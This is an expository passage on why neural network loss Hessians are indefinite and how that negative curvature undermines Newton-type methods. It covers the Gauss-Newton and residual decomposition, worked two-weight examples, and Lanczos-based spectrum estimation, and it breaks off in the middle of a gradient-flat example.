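# Indefinite Hessians in neural network training and the instability of Newton-type methods

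## What is the Hessian, and what does Newton's method need from it?

The Hessian of a function is the matrix of its second derivatives. In machine learning the function is usually the loss, which measures how badly a neural network performs on its training data, and the Hessian describes how the loss curves around the network's current weights. Newton's method chooses its steps by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian. Several tools for analysing trained models use the same inverse, such as influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if a given example were removed from its training data. These methods all rely on the loss curving upward in every direction, as a bowl-shaped function does. This condition usually fails for neural networks, whose loss tends to curve downward in some directions.

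### Curvature and the quadratic model

A network has P parameters (its adjustable weights), listed in a vector θ, and its loss is L(θ). The gradient g is the vector of the P first derivatives ∂L/∂θᵢ, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent, the basic training method, repeatedly takes a small step in the opposite direction, replacing θ with θ − ηg, where the constant η is the learning rate.

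The Hessian H is a P × P matrix. Its entry in row i and column j is ∂²L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ, the rate at which the slope along parameter i changes as parameter j changes. The order of the two derivatives does not matter for a smooth loss, so H is symmetric.

The curvature of the loss along a unit vector v is its second derivative in that direction, vᵀHv. Grosse explains in *Taylor Approximations*, a set of lecture notes on neural network training, that the loss curves upward along v if this number is positive and downward if it is negative. Because H is symmetric, it has P mutually perpendicular eigenvectors, which multiplication by H only rescales or flips, satisfying Hv = λv. The curvature along an eigenvector is its eigenvalue λ. In any other direction, the curvature is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so the largest and smallest eigenvalues bound every curvature at that point.

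Gradient and Hessian together give the local quadratic model of the loss, its second-order Taylor approximation for a small step s:

L(θ + s) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀs + ½ sᵀHs

The model splits into P separate parabolas, one along each eigenvector. If gᵢ and sᵢ are the components of the gradient and the step along eigenvector i, that direction contributes gᵢsᵢ + ½λᵢsᵢ² to the model. The parabola opens upward when λᵢ is positive, opens downward when λᵢ is negative, and becomes a straight line when λᵢ is zero.

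The signs of a symmetric matrix's eigenvalues determine whether it is definite, semidefinite or indefinite. The signs of the Hessian's eigenvalues also help classify stationary points, where the gradient is zero and the second-order Taylor expansion therefore has no linear term.

| Name | Eigenvalues | If the gradient is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Positive definite | all positive | a local minimum |
| Positive semidefinite (PSD) | none negative | a minimum is possible; any zero eigenvalue leaves it open |
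| Indefinite | some positive, some negative | a saddle point |
| Singular | at least one zero | flat to second order in some direction |

The last row overlaps with others, since a singular matrix can be PSD or indefinite. A saddle point is a stationary point from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. The standard example, which Udell (2025) gives in *Optimality conditions and convexity*, is x² − y² at the origin, where H has eigenvalues 2 and −2. In a flat direction, where the second derivative is zero, the Hessian alone cannot distinguish a minimum from a maximum. For example, x⁴ has a minimum at x = 0 and −x⁴ has a maximum, but both have a second derivative of zero there.

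These names describe the matrix at a point, whether or not the gradient is zero there. In the middle of training, a network's gradient is usually nonzero, and its Hessian can be indefinite without any saddle point nearby.

### The Newton step

Newton's method jumps to the stationary point of the quadratic model. The derivative of the model with respect to s is g + Hs. Setting it to zero gives Hs = −g, and if H has an inverse,

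s = −H⁻¹g

*Newton's Method*, course notes by Davenport and Romberg from Georgia Tech, derives the step this way for convex functions, where the model's stationary point is its exact minimiser. Along each eigenvector, the formula reduces to sᵢ = −gᵢ/λᵢ. This divides the slope gᵢ by the curvature λᵢ, so for a given slope the method takes longer steps where curvature is low and shorter steps where it is high.

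The function L = ½(100x² + y²) illustrates the advantage. Its graph is a long, narrow valley, steep along x and shallow along y. Its gradient is (100x, y), and H is diagonal with eigenvalues 100 and 1.

Each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − 100η and y by 1 − η. The steep direction limits the learning rate, because x shrinks only if η is below 0.02, which is 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue. At η = 0.021, every step multiplies x by −1.1, so an x that starts at 1 grows to about 117 after 50 steps. At η = 0.01, the first step sets x to 0, but y shrinks by only 1% per step and takes 459 steps to fall from 1 to below 0.01. The best fixed rate, 2/101, brings both coordinates below 0.01 in 231 steps.

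A better choice of step length does not necessarily help. The textbook chapter *Unconstrained minimization* applies exact line search to the same family of functions, choosing the best distance along the negative gradient at every step. From the starting point x = 1, y = 100, its formula shows that each step multiplies the loss by (99/101)², a reduction of about 4%. Progress is this slow because the condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, is 100. According to the chapter, gradient descent becomes useless in practice at condition numbers of around 1,000 or more.

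Newton's method divides 100x by 100 and y by 1, so its step is (−x, −y), which lands on the minimum from any starting point. Rescaling the steep axis with u = 10x turns the valley into the round bowl ½(u² + y²), which gradient descent with η = 1 minimizes in one step. Newton's method gets the same result without the rescaling because, as Davenport and Romberg point out, its iterates are the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates.

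### Two assumptions behind the one-step success

The valley is an easy case for Newton's method because the Hessian's eigenvalues are all positive and the loss is itself quadratic, which makes the quadratic model exact.

If every eigenvalue of H is positive, the Newton step s starts downhill, because the slope of the loss along it, gᵀs = −gᵀH⁻¹g, is negative for every nonzero gradient g. If an eigenvalue λᵢ is negative, descent is no longer guaranteed, because dividing by λᵢ turns that component of the step uphill. If an eigenvalue is zero, H has no inverse, and the quadratic model has either no stationary point or infinitely many.

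The classical convergence theory depends heavily on this assumption. Davenport and Romberg suppose that every curvature lies between a positive constant m and a larger constant M, and that the Hessian changes at a rate of at most K as the parameters move. Newton's method with a line search then passes through two phases. In the first, each step lowers the loss by at least m⁵/(2M²K²). In the second, close to the minimum, the error roughly squares at every step, and about six steps shrink the theory's error bound by a factor of 10²⁰. The method's reputation comes from the second phase, but the decrease guaranteed in the first is proportional to m⁵, so halving m makes it 32 times smaller, and at m = 0 the theory guarantees no decrease.

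The quadratic model can also give a bad step when every curvature is positive. Consider L(x) = √(1 + x²), which curves upward everywhere and has a single minimum at 0. The Newton step sends x to −x³. From x = 0.5 the iterates are −0.125, then about 0.002, and they converge quickly to 0. From x = 2 they are −8, then 512, and they diverge. Far from the minimum the function is nearly straight, so the parabola that matches it there is very shallow and has its lowest point far past 0.

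This second failure is easier to repair because the direction from x = 2 is still downhill. A line search will fix it by shortening the step until the loss falls, but this doesn't work when the direction points uphill.

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, compared the actual pretraining of language models of up to 787 million parameters with training on a quadratic approximation. The approximate version diverged at any learning rate because of persistent negative curvature, while real training stayed stable. Even after they removed the effect of negative curvature, the approximation often diverged at learning rates only slightly above the one in use; in one illustrated run, a rate 1.2 times as large was enough. This remaining divergence disappeared when the learning rate or the batch of training examples was small enough.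 These comparisons follow the quadratic over many steps, so it could still be accurate for one short step, but they suggest that it may be unreliable for the long steps Newton's method can take.

### Using the Hessian without storing it

Even where both assumptions hold, a large network's Hessian is too big to store, so −H⁻¹g cannot be computed directly. A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, which take up 4 exabytes at four bytes each, or about 2 exabytes if symmetry is used to store only half of them. A single vector with one entry per parameter takes about 4 gigabytes at the same precision, according to *Navigating LLM Valley*, a survey of optimizers (Ranganath, 2026).

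Much smaller models already have this problem. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) estimates that the Hessian of a vision model with 22 million parameters would take up 1.9 petabytes and require months of GPU time to assemble. The number of operations needed to find its eigenvalues by standard dense methods grows with the cube of P, and the paper calls this step infeasible. Lin's 2020 lecture slides, *Newton Methods for Neural Networks*, conclude that "a direct use of Newton for deep learning is hopeless".

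The way round this is to notice that most algorithms never need H itself. They need the product Hv for particular vectors v, and that product is only another vector of length P. Pearlmutter (1993), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, starts from the fact that H describes how the gradient changes. Move the parameters a small distance r along v, and the gradient changes by approximately rHv, so

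Hv ≈ [g(θ + rv) − g(θ)] / r

The formula computes the product from two gradient evaluations, without forming H. In the valley example, with v = (1, 1), it returns (100, 1), which is exactly Hv.

The difference formula is crude if r is large, and if r is tiny, the computer subtracts two nearly identical vectors and loses most of its digits to rounding. Pearlmutter solved this by taking the limit r → 0 analytically. He differentiated every line of the gradient computation with respect to r, which yields a second computation of about the same size that outputs Hv without approximation. Modern software does this automatically. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (Blondel and Roulet, 2024) compares four ways of composing the differentiation steps and recommends computing the gradient by backpropagation, which works backwards through the network, and then differentiating that computation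 forwards along v. Forward differentiation for both stages is best avoided because it increases the computation by a further factor of P.

The difference formula is being used again, now for very large models, because it fits the way engineers split them across many machines. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) apply it to language models of up to 100 billion parameters, evaluating the gradient at θ + εv and θ − εv for a small ε. Each Hessian-vector product takes about two gradient evaluations. Rounding is still a concern. They report a typical error of around 10⁻⁵ in 32-bit arithmetic but around 10⁻² in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training.

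Newton's method has to multiply by the inverse of H, but a Hessian-vector product multiplies by H itself. Iterative solvers therefore search for the s that satisfies Hs = −g, using one product per iteration. The usual solver, the conjugate gradient method, requires H to be positive definite, so the signs of the eigenvalues affect how the step can be computed as well as its direction. For other matrices, Pearlmutter suggests minimising the squared length of Hs + g instead, which squares the condition number. In the valley that would turn 100 into 10,000, and the number of products such a solver needs rises with the condition number.

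### Convex losses and neural networks

Convex functions satisfy the sign requirement. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. For a twice-differentiable function, this is equivalent to having a PSD Hessian at every point. A convex loss has no negative Hessian eigenvalues, and each of its stationary points is a global minimum, but it can have flat directions, which still cause problems for Newton's method.

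A function is convex only if its Hessian is positive semidefinite at every point, and Udell warns against inferring convexity from a single Hessian. The cubic (x − 1)(x − 3)(x − 5) has second derivative 6x − 18, which is positive at x = 4 and negative at x = 2. Someone who measured the curvature only at x = 4 could easily conclude that the function is convex.

The loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights, even when it is a convex function of the network's outputs.

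## Why does a neural network's loss have negative curvature?

A neural network turns its weights θ into outputs z, and a loss function ℓ(z) measures how far those outputs are from the right answers. The usual choices of ℓ, such as squared error and cross-entropy, are convex in z. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. In this case z is the logits, the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities. Negative curvature must therefore come from how the outputs depend on the weights.

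### Splitting the Hessian

By the chain rule, the slope of the loss along weight θᵢ is Σₖ (∂ℓ/∂zₖ)(∂zₖ/∂θᵢ), a sum over the outputs. Both factors change when another weight θⱼ moves, so differentiating again produces two terms:

H = JᵀAJ + Σₖ (∂ℓ/∂zₖ) ∇²zₖ

J is the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A is the Hessian of ℓ with respect to the outputs, and ∇²zₖ is the Hessian of output k with respect to the weights. On a training set, both terms are averages over the examples.

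The term JᵀAJ is the Gauss-Newton matrix G. The sum is the residual term R, which some papers call the functional Hessian. Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025) write in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* that G "captures the curvature of the loss function, but drops the curvature of the model". If the outputs are linear in the weights, every ∇²zₖ is zero, and Blondel and Roulet note that H and G are then equal.

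The curvature of the loss along any direction v is vᵀGv + vᵀRv. The first term is the curvature of ℓ along Jv, the change in the outputs that v produces. If ℓ is convex, this term cannot be negative, so the loss can curve downward along v only if vᵀRv is negative and larger in magnitude than vᵀGv.

The factors ∂ℓ/∂zₖ are the network's errors. For squared error, ½(z − y)², the factor is z − y. For cross-entropy, it is the predicted probability of answer k, minus 1 if k is the correct answer. R is therefore nonzero only if the network makes errors and its outputs are nonlinear in its weights.

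### A network with two weights

The smallest network with two layers has one input, one hidden unit and one output. With the input fixed at 1 and no activation function, the output is w₁w₂. If the target is 1, the loss is

L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)²

Write e = w₁w₂ − 1 for the error. The gradient is (e·w₂, e·w₁), and the matrices, with a semicolon between rows, are

G = [w₂², w₁w₂ ; w₁w₂, w₁²]

R = [0, e ; e, 0]

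H = [w₂², 2w₁w₂ − 1 ; 2w₁w₂ − 1, w₁²]

The loss is zero on the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1. On the diagonal w₁ = w₂, H has eigenvectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and G has zero curvature along (1, −1).

| Point | Loss | Error e | G along (1, 1) | R along (1, 1) | H along (1, 1) | H along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| (0.3, 0.3) | 0.414 | −0.91 | 0.18 | −0.91 | −0.73 | 0.91 |
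| (0.8, 0.8) | 0.065 | −0.36 | 1.28 | −0.36 | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (1.1, 1.1) | 0.022 | 0.21 | 2.42 | 0.21 | 2.63 | −0.21 |

The origin is a saddle point, where H has eigenvalues +1 and −1. At (0.3, 0.3) the gradient is (−0.273, −0.273) and H is also indefinite, with eigenvalues 0.91 and −0.73. Gradient descent from this point moves along the diagonal, the direction of negative curvature, towards the minimum at (1, 1). The slope gets steeper at first because each weight multiplies the effect of the other, then starts to level off once both weights exceed about 0.58.

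### Layers multiply each other

If w₂ is fixed, L is an upward-opening parabola in w₁ with curvature w₂². Likewise, L has curvature w₁² in w₂ when w₁ is fixed. Negative curvature appears only when the weights in both layers change together.

*Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps* (Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann, 2021) derives the general version for deep linear networks, which multiply their input by a chain of weight matrices. Under squared error, the block of H that belongs to a single layer comes entirely from G and does not depend on the labels. R contributes only to the blocks that pair different layers, where its size depends on Ω, the average product of the output errors with the inputs. Ω corresponds to e in the two-weight network. *The Hessian perspective into the Nature of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) finds that in convolutional networks,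 too, R is zero in the within-layer blocks and involves Ω in the others.

The same pattern holds for the most common nonlinearity, the ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) gives the example u = w₂·ReLU(w₁x). Away from the kink at zero, u is linear in each weight separately, so both pure second derivatives are zero. The mixed derivative ∂²u/∂w₁∂w₂ equals x whenever the unit is active. In a deeper ReLU network, the output is also linear in the weights of any one layer, as long as no unit switches on or off.

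A ReLU network can have a nonzero R even though it is piecewise linear in its inputs, because it is a sum of products in its weights. In *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures*, Bolshim and Kugaevskikh (2026) separate dependence on the inputs from dependence on the weights and find that R generally remains nonzero because of the mixed derivatives.

The within-layer blocks of R are zero, so its diagonal is zero, and therefore so is its trace. Because the trace of a symmetric matrix is the sum of its eigenvalues, R must have both positive and negative eigenvalues unless it is the zero matrix.

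This argument fails for smooth activation functions such as GELU, a rounded version of ReLU. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024) point out in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* that the diagonal of R depends on the activation's second derivative, which is zero for ReLU away from the kink but not for GELU. With GELU, even a single weight can produce negative curvature. For example, the loss ½(GELU(w) − 1)² has curvature of about −0.55 at w = 0. GELU has value 0, slope 0.5 and second derivative about 0.80 there, so G is 0.25 and R is about −0.80.

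A different argument also covers smooth activations. Most networks end in a linear layer, so the block of R for that layer is zero whatever the activation. If R has a nonzero block B pairing the last layer with earlier ones, there are changes a to the last layer and b to the earlier layers with aᵀBb ≠ 0. Along the combined change (a, tb), R contributes 2t·aᵀBb plus a term in t². For small t the linear term dominates, and it changes sign with t, so R is indefinite.

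### From an indefinite R to an indefinite Hessian

H can be positive definite even when R is indefinite. At (0.8, 0.8) in the two-weight network, R has eigenvalues 0.36 and −0.36, but G adds 1.28 in the direction where R is negative, so both eigenvalues of H are positive. For this network, H is positive definite whenever w₁w₂ is between ⅓ and 1.

Whether H has a negative eigenvalue depends partly on the size of the errors. In *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, Petersen and Zech (2025) consider squared error with the weights and inputs fixed and the labels changed so that every error is multiplied by λ. G stays the same because it does not depend on the labels, while R is multiplied by λ. If R has a negative eigenvalue, H must have one too when λ is large enough. When λ is small, H can still have negative eigenvalues, but they must be close to zero. In the two-weight network at (0.3,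 0.3) with a target of t instead of 1, the eigenvalues of H are 0.27 − t and t − 0.09. Both are positive when t is between 0.09 and 0.27, and one is negative when t is outside that range.

G can cancel R's negative curvature only in directions that change the outputs. Its null space contains the directions that leave the outputs constant to first order, and in those directions H has the same curvature as R. The rank of G is at most the number of training examples times the number of outputs per example. An overparametrised network has more weights than that, often far more, so G's null space is large.

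Adding a second hidden unit to the example eliminates the region in which H was positive definite. The network u₁w₁ + u₂w₂ has four weights, and R has eigenvalues e, e, −e and −e. With one training example and one output, G still has rank one, so its null space has three dimensions. The directions in which R has curvature −|e| form a plane, and in four dimensions a plane and a three-dimensional subspace through the origin share at least a line. H has curvature −|e| along that line, so it has a negative eigenvalue wherever the error is not zero.

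More generally, the number of negative eigenvalues of H is at least the number for R minus the rank of G. A linear network with 784 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and 10 outputs has 794,000 weights. By the formula of Singh and colleagues, the rank of G is at most 7,840, about 1% of the number of weights. R has one negative eigenvalue for each combination of a hidden unit and a nonzero singular value of Ω. If Ω has full rank, R has 10,000 negative eigenvalues, so H has at least 2,160. With 784 or fewer hidden units, this count no longer guarantees that H has any, although H may still be indefinite.

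### Symmetries and saddle points

Some of G's null directions come from symmetries. Multiplying w₁ by a nonzero constant c and dividing w₂ by c leaves w₁w₂ unchanged. *A Geometric Approach of Gradient Descent Algorithms in Linear Neural Networks* (Chitour, Liao and Couillet, 2018) lists the corresponding symmetries of deep linear networks, in which one can rescale or rotate a layer and undo the change in the next. In a plain ReLU network, each hidden unit has its own rescaling symmetry, because multiplying its incoming weights and bias by a positive c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's output unchanged.

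These symmetries determine the curvature exactly. Multiply the incoming weights a (with the bias) by eᵗ and the outgoing weights b by e⁻ᵗ. The loss is constant along this path, so its first and second derivatives in t are zero. At t = 0 the path has velocity v = (a, −b) and acceleration (a, b). If gₐ and g_b are the matching parts of the gradient, the first derivative gives gₐ·a = g_b·b, and the second gives

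vᵀHv = −(gₐ·a + g_b·b) = −2gₐ·a

The right-hand side is negative when gₐ·a is positive, that is, when gradient descent is shrinking the unit's incoming weights. One such unit is enough to give H a negative eigenvalue. In the two-weight network at (1.1, 1.1), the output is too large and gradient descent shrinks both weights. The right-hand side divided by the squared length of v is −0.21 there, as in the table. At (0.3, 0.3) the weights are growing, and the same quotient is 0.91.

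Symmetries also create saddle points. Petersen and Zech note that reordering a network's hidden units does not change the function it computes, so many points in weight space give the same function. If two units have identical incoming and outgoing weights, they have identical gradients, so gradient descent cannot separate them and the network behaves like one with fewer units. Any minimum of the loss among such tied networks is a stationary point of the full loss, and it is a saddle point if some small difference between the two units would lower the loss. The saddle at the origin of the two-weight network comes from a sign symmetry. Flipping the signs of both weights maps one branch of the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1 onto the other and leaves only the origin fixed.

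Saddle points do not always have negative curvature. The three-layer loss ½(w₁w₂w₃ − 1)² has a saddle at the origin where every entry of H is zero, because each second derivative contains at least one weight as a factor. Moving from the origin along (1, 1, 1) lowers the loss only at third order. Chitour and colleagues identify such Hessians as the obstacle to extending their main theorem to deeper networks. In that theorem, they prove that for linear networks with one hidden layer and almost all training data, gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps reaches a global minimum from almost every starting point. Saddles in these one-hidden-layer networks are therefore a much smaller problem for gradient descent than the indefinite Hessian is for Newton's method.

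### When the residual term shrinks

R vanishes if the network fits every training example exactly, because all the factors ∂ℓ/∂zₖ are then zero. A zero gradient does not guarantee this. At the origin of the two-weight network, the gradient is zero but R has eigenvalues of 1 and −1. Dauphin and colleagues note that researchers often drop R because it vanishes at a perfect fit, but they report an experiment in which it affects training before then. They trained image classifiers with a penalty on the size of the gradient, which brings the Hessian into the update. Without the penalty, ReLU and GELU networks both reached 76.8% accuracy on the ImageNet dataset. With it, the GELU networks improved and the ReLU networks got worse. The penalty became helpful for ReLU when they gave it an artificial second derivative, and stopped helping GELU when they removed its second derivative. Neither change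 altered the networks' outputs.

R also becomes small in very wide networks. Hong and colleagues explain that, with suitable initialisation and a small learning rate, the outputs of such a network stay close to a linear function of the weights throughout training. In a wide version of the running example, let the output be the sum of M products uₘwₘ divided by √M, with weights of size about 1. The nonzero eigenvalue of G is then about 2, and the eigenvalues of R are e/√M and −e/√M, each repeated M times. With 10,000 hidden units, R's eigenvalues are only ±0.01e. But G still has rank one, so at least 9,999 of H's 20,000 eigenvalues are negative as long as e is not zero.

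The errors can also cancel. Suppose the two-weight network has two training examples with the same input and targets of 0 and 2. The best output is 1, which leaves errors of +1 and −1. The network fits neither example, but both errors multiply the same second derivative, so R averages to zero. More generally, if labels follow the probabilities the model predicts for each input, the expected value of every error is zero. Blondel and Roulet show that, for standard losses including cross-entropy, averaging the Hessian over labels drawn from the model's predictions gives exactly G. This cancellation requires the predictions to be right for each input. If the model is overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others, the errors multiply different second derivatives and may not cancel.

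### Language models and attention

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, and text is not fully predictable. If two continuations are equally likely, the best possible model gives each a probability of 0.5, and its error on the token that follows is always −0.5. Outside passages the model has memorised, its per-token errors never reach zero, so exact fitting cannot eliminate R.

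Cancellation between examples is more relevant. If a model predicted the true probabilities, R would average to zero over all possible text. On a sample of N independent examples, each entry of R would fluctuate around zero in proportion to 1/√N, and even small fluctuations can make an eigenvalue negative in the null space of G. A real model also makes systematic errors, and their contribution to R does not average out however large the sample.

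Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, add a further source of curvature in their attention layers. Ormaniec, Dangel and Singh (2024), in *What Does It Mean to Be a Transformer?*, derived the Hessian of a single attention layer under squared error. The layer's output is

softmax(XW_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ/√d) X W_V

X contains one row per token, and d is the number of columns of W_Q. The query and key matrices W_Q and W_K produce a score for every pair of tokens, and softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The output is a weighted average of the tokens, multiplied by the value matrix W_V.

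The output is linear in W_V, so the value block of R is zero, as in a ReLU network. The query and key weights pass through the softmax, which is curved, so their blocks of R are generally nonzero. The Hessian can therefore be indefinite even within the query weights alone. When Ormaniec and colleagues removed the softmax, the within-matrix blocks of R became zero and the corresponding blocks of H became PSD. They suggest that softmax may explain why Park and Kim found more negative eigenvalues in transformers than in convolutional networks, though these were smaller in magnitude.

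The product W_Q W_Kᵀ is also a matrix version of w₁w₂. Multiplying W_Q on the right by any invertible d × d matrix, and W_K by that matrix's inverse transpose, leaves the layer's output unchanged. With d = 64 and W_Q of full rank, these symmetries give G 4,096 null directions in a single layer. Replacing the product with one matrix removes the symmetries, and Ormaniec and colleagues find that it also removes part of R.

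They checked the theory on one transformer block of GPT-2 at initialisation, trained with cross-entropy on an addition task. If the token embeddings are scaled by σ, G's contribution to the Hessian's query block should grow as σ⁶ and R's as σ⁵. The measured query block grew as σ⁵, which suggests that R supplies most of the curvature there. Its entries were about a hundred times smaller than those of the value block, so a sizeable R in the query block may have little effect on the largest eigenvalues of the full Hessian. It is unclear how far this carries over to a trained model with many layers.

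In *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved that a classifier's Hessian at random initialisation becomes nearly block-diagonal within each layer as the number of possible answers, C, grows. Each block corresponds to one hidden unit or answer. Relative to the blocks, the remaining entries shrink as 1/√C in the hidden layer and 1/C in the output layer. For a language model, C is the vocabulary size, which is 128,000 tokens in DeepSeek-V3. The proofs cover only linear models and networks with one hidden layer.

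In a ReLU network these within-layer entries come from G, so the theorem does not bound R, which lies between layers. The evidence on R is experimental. Dong and colleagues trained a small network with cross-entropy on synthetic data and saw a striped pattern in the between-layer entries at initialisation. The pattern faded during training. A Hessian that looks nearly block-diagonal can still have negative eigenvalues, because small between-layer entries are enough to produce them where G is zero. Deleting the between-layer entries from a ReLU network's Hessian removes every negative eigenvalue, but in a transformer some can remain in the query and key blocks.

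## How much negative curvature do real networks have?

The decomposition into G and R shows where negative eigenvalues come from, but not how many a trained network has or how large they are. Researchers use Hessian-vector products to estimate the distribution of the eigenvalues, called the spectrum. In small image classifiers, the negative eigenvalues are tiny by the end of training, but they can remain substantial in networks that do not fit their data exactly, including language models.

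### Estimating a spectrum without the matrix

The standard method is stochastic Lanczos quadrature, which starts from a probe, a random vector with one entry per weight. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao, 2019) applied the method to networks with tens of millions of weights.

1. Scale the probe to length 1 and call it q₁.
2. Compute Hq₁ and record α₁ = q₁ᵀHq₁, the curvature along q₁.
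3. Subtract α₁q₁ from Hq₁. Record the length of the remainder as β₁, then scale the remainder to length 1. This is q₂, which is perpendicular to q₁.
4. Do the same with q₂, q₃ and so on, each time also subtracting the component along the previous vector, until there are m vectors.
5. Build an m × m matrix T with the α values on its diagonal, the β values on either side of the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
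6. Find the eigenvalues of T, called Ritz values. Give each one a weight, the square of the first entry of its unit eigenvector.

Steps 2 to 4 are the Lanczos recursion. T is small enough to diagonalize exactly, and its weighted Ritz values approximate the spectrum of H. Roughly speaking, each Ritz value represents a group of neighbouring eigenvalues, and its weight is the group's total share of the probe (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026, *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*). A random probe has the same expected share along every eigenvector, so averaging over probes counts all the eigenvalues equally.

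In the two-weight network at (0.3, 0.3), H is [0.09, −0.82 ; −0.82, 0.09]. Multiplying H by the probe (1, 0) gives (0.09, −0.82), so α₁ is 0.09 and β₁ is 0.82. The second step gives α₂ = 0.09. The eigenvalues of T are then 0.91 and −0.73, each with weight ½, which matches the spectrum of H exactly. After only one step, T would have been the single number 0.09, and the negative eigenvalue would have been missed.

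The choice of probe matters in such a small network. The probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both eigenvectors, so the recursion stops immediately and finds only one eigenvalue, −0.73 for the first probe and 0.91 for the second. In a large network, a random probe overlaps with many eigenvectors. Meterez and colleagues found that one probe was enough for a model with 150 million parameters, and that extra computation was better used for more steps.

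Ghorbani and colleagues replace each Ritz value with a narrow bell curve to produce a smooth density. They checked the result on a network with 15,910 weights, small enough for an exact calculation. With 90 steps and 10 probes, the area between the estimated and exact curves was about 0.0012, where the area under each curve is 1. Larger networks take much more time. One probe of ResNet-18, an image classifier, on the ImageNet dataset took about half as long as training the model.

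### Sources of error

The first source of error is running too few steps. The recursion finds the extremes of the spectrum first and the crowded region near zero last. As a rule of thumb, Meterez and colleagues expect m steps to resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest, which is 1 in 100 for 10 steps and about 1 in 1.4 million for 1,200 steps. An indefinite Hessian roughly halves the effective number of steps, because the recursion has to resolve both ends of the spectrum before it reaches the middle.

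Running too few steps cannot show negative curvature where there is none. Each Ritz value is the curvature of the loss along some direction, so it lies between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of H. If the Hessian-vector products are accurate, a short run tends to understate how negative the smallest eigenvalue is.

Inaccurate Hessian-vector products are more dangerous. The difference formula that Granziol and Juarev use gives the average of Hv over the segment from θ − εv to θ + εv. Along the diagonal at (0.3, 0.3), where the true curvature is −0.73, the formula gives −0.725 for ε = 0.1 but −0.23 for ε = 1. This error grows as ε², while rounding error grows as 1/ε when ε shrinks, so an intermediate ε is best.

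Granziol and Juarev tested this on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on the Pile, a public text collection. Isolated large eigenvalues stood out clearly for ε between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻², the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. A symmetric matrix of pure noise has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, so numerical noise can create negative eigenvalues that the true Hessian does not have.

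Low precision also affects the recursion itself. Rounding gradually destroys the right angles between the vectors, and the algorithm then finds duplicates of earlier eigenvalues, called ghost eigenvalues. Re-orthogonalisation corrects this by storing every vector and subtracting from each new one its components along all the others. Without it, Meterez and colleagues lost accuracy after about 100 steps. Storing the vectors took about 750 gigabytes, spread over 16 GPUs, and they also lost accuracy when they stored the vectors as 16-bit numbers. Granziol and Juarev found that bfloat16 storage made little difference on Pythia-160M, but they were looking for isolated outliers, not structure deep in the tail.

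Papers also differ in which eigenvalues they count as negative. *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (2026) defines negative spectral mass as the share of eigenvalues below zero by more than 0.1% of the largest eigenvalue. *WinQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats eigenvalues between −0.001 and 0.001 as zero. In a smoothed density, half of the bell curve around a zero eigenvalue falls on the negative side. The percentages in different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

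### Random landscapes and the search for critical points

The first prediction about negative eigenvalues in high dimensions came from physics. Bray and Dean (2007) studied the critical (stationary) points of random Gaussian functions of many variables. The index of a critical point is the fraction of its Hessian eigenvalues that are negative. They showed that nearly all critical points lie close to a single curve on which the index rises with the function value. The eigenvalues follow a semicircular distribution that shifts towards negative values as the function value rises. Near the global minimum, all the eigenvalues are positive.

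If neural networks behaved like this, almost every critical point with a high loss would be a saddle point, and almost every local minimum would be nearly as good as the global one. This would help explain why training rarely gets stuck at a bad solution. But a network's loss is not a random Gaussian function, so the prediction needed testing.

Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, searched for critical points of the loss in small networks trained on shrunken images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). They used Newton's method because it is attracted to saddle points as well as minima. On MNIST they ran 200 searches, half from weights reached during training, with a little noise added, and half from random weights. On CIFAR-10 they started from networks at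 various stages of training.

The points lay along a rising curve, as Bray and Dean's theory predicted. The eigenvalues also shifted towards negative values as the loss increased, but their distribution was not a semicircle. It had a large peak at zero, so the Hessians were nearly singular.

That peak is the basis of an objection by Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*. Methods that search for critical points often try to minimise the squared length of the gradient, ½‖g‖². The gradient of this quantity, Hg, is zero at a critical point, where g = 0, but also wherever a nonzero g lies in the null space of H. Frye and colleagues call these latter points gradient-flat. The loss has a slope there, but to second order the slope does not change along the gradient.

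The two-weight network has a gradient-flat point at about (0.577, 0.577). The gradient is (−0.385, −0.385), and the curvature along (1, 1) is zero. A search would not stop there because the gradient is at its longest along that part of the diagonal. Frye and colleagues give an example where it would:

f(x, y) = ¼x⁴ − 3x² + 9x + 0.9y⁴ + 5y² + 40

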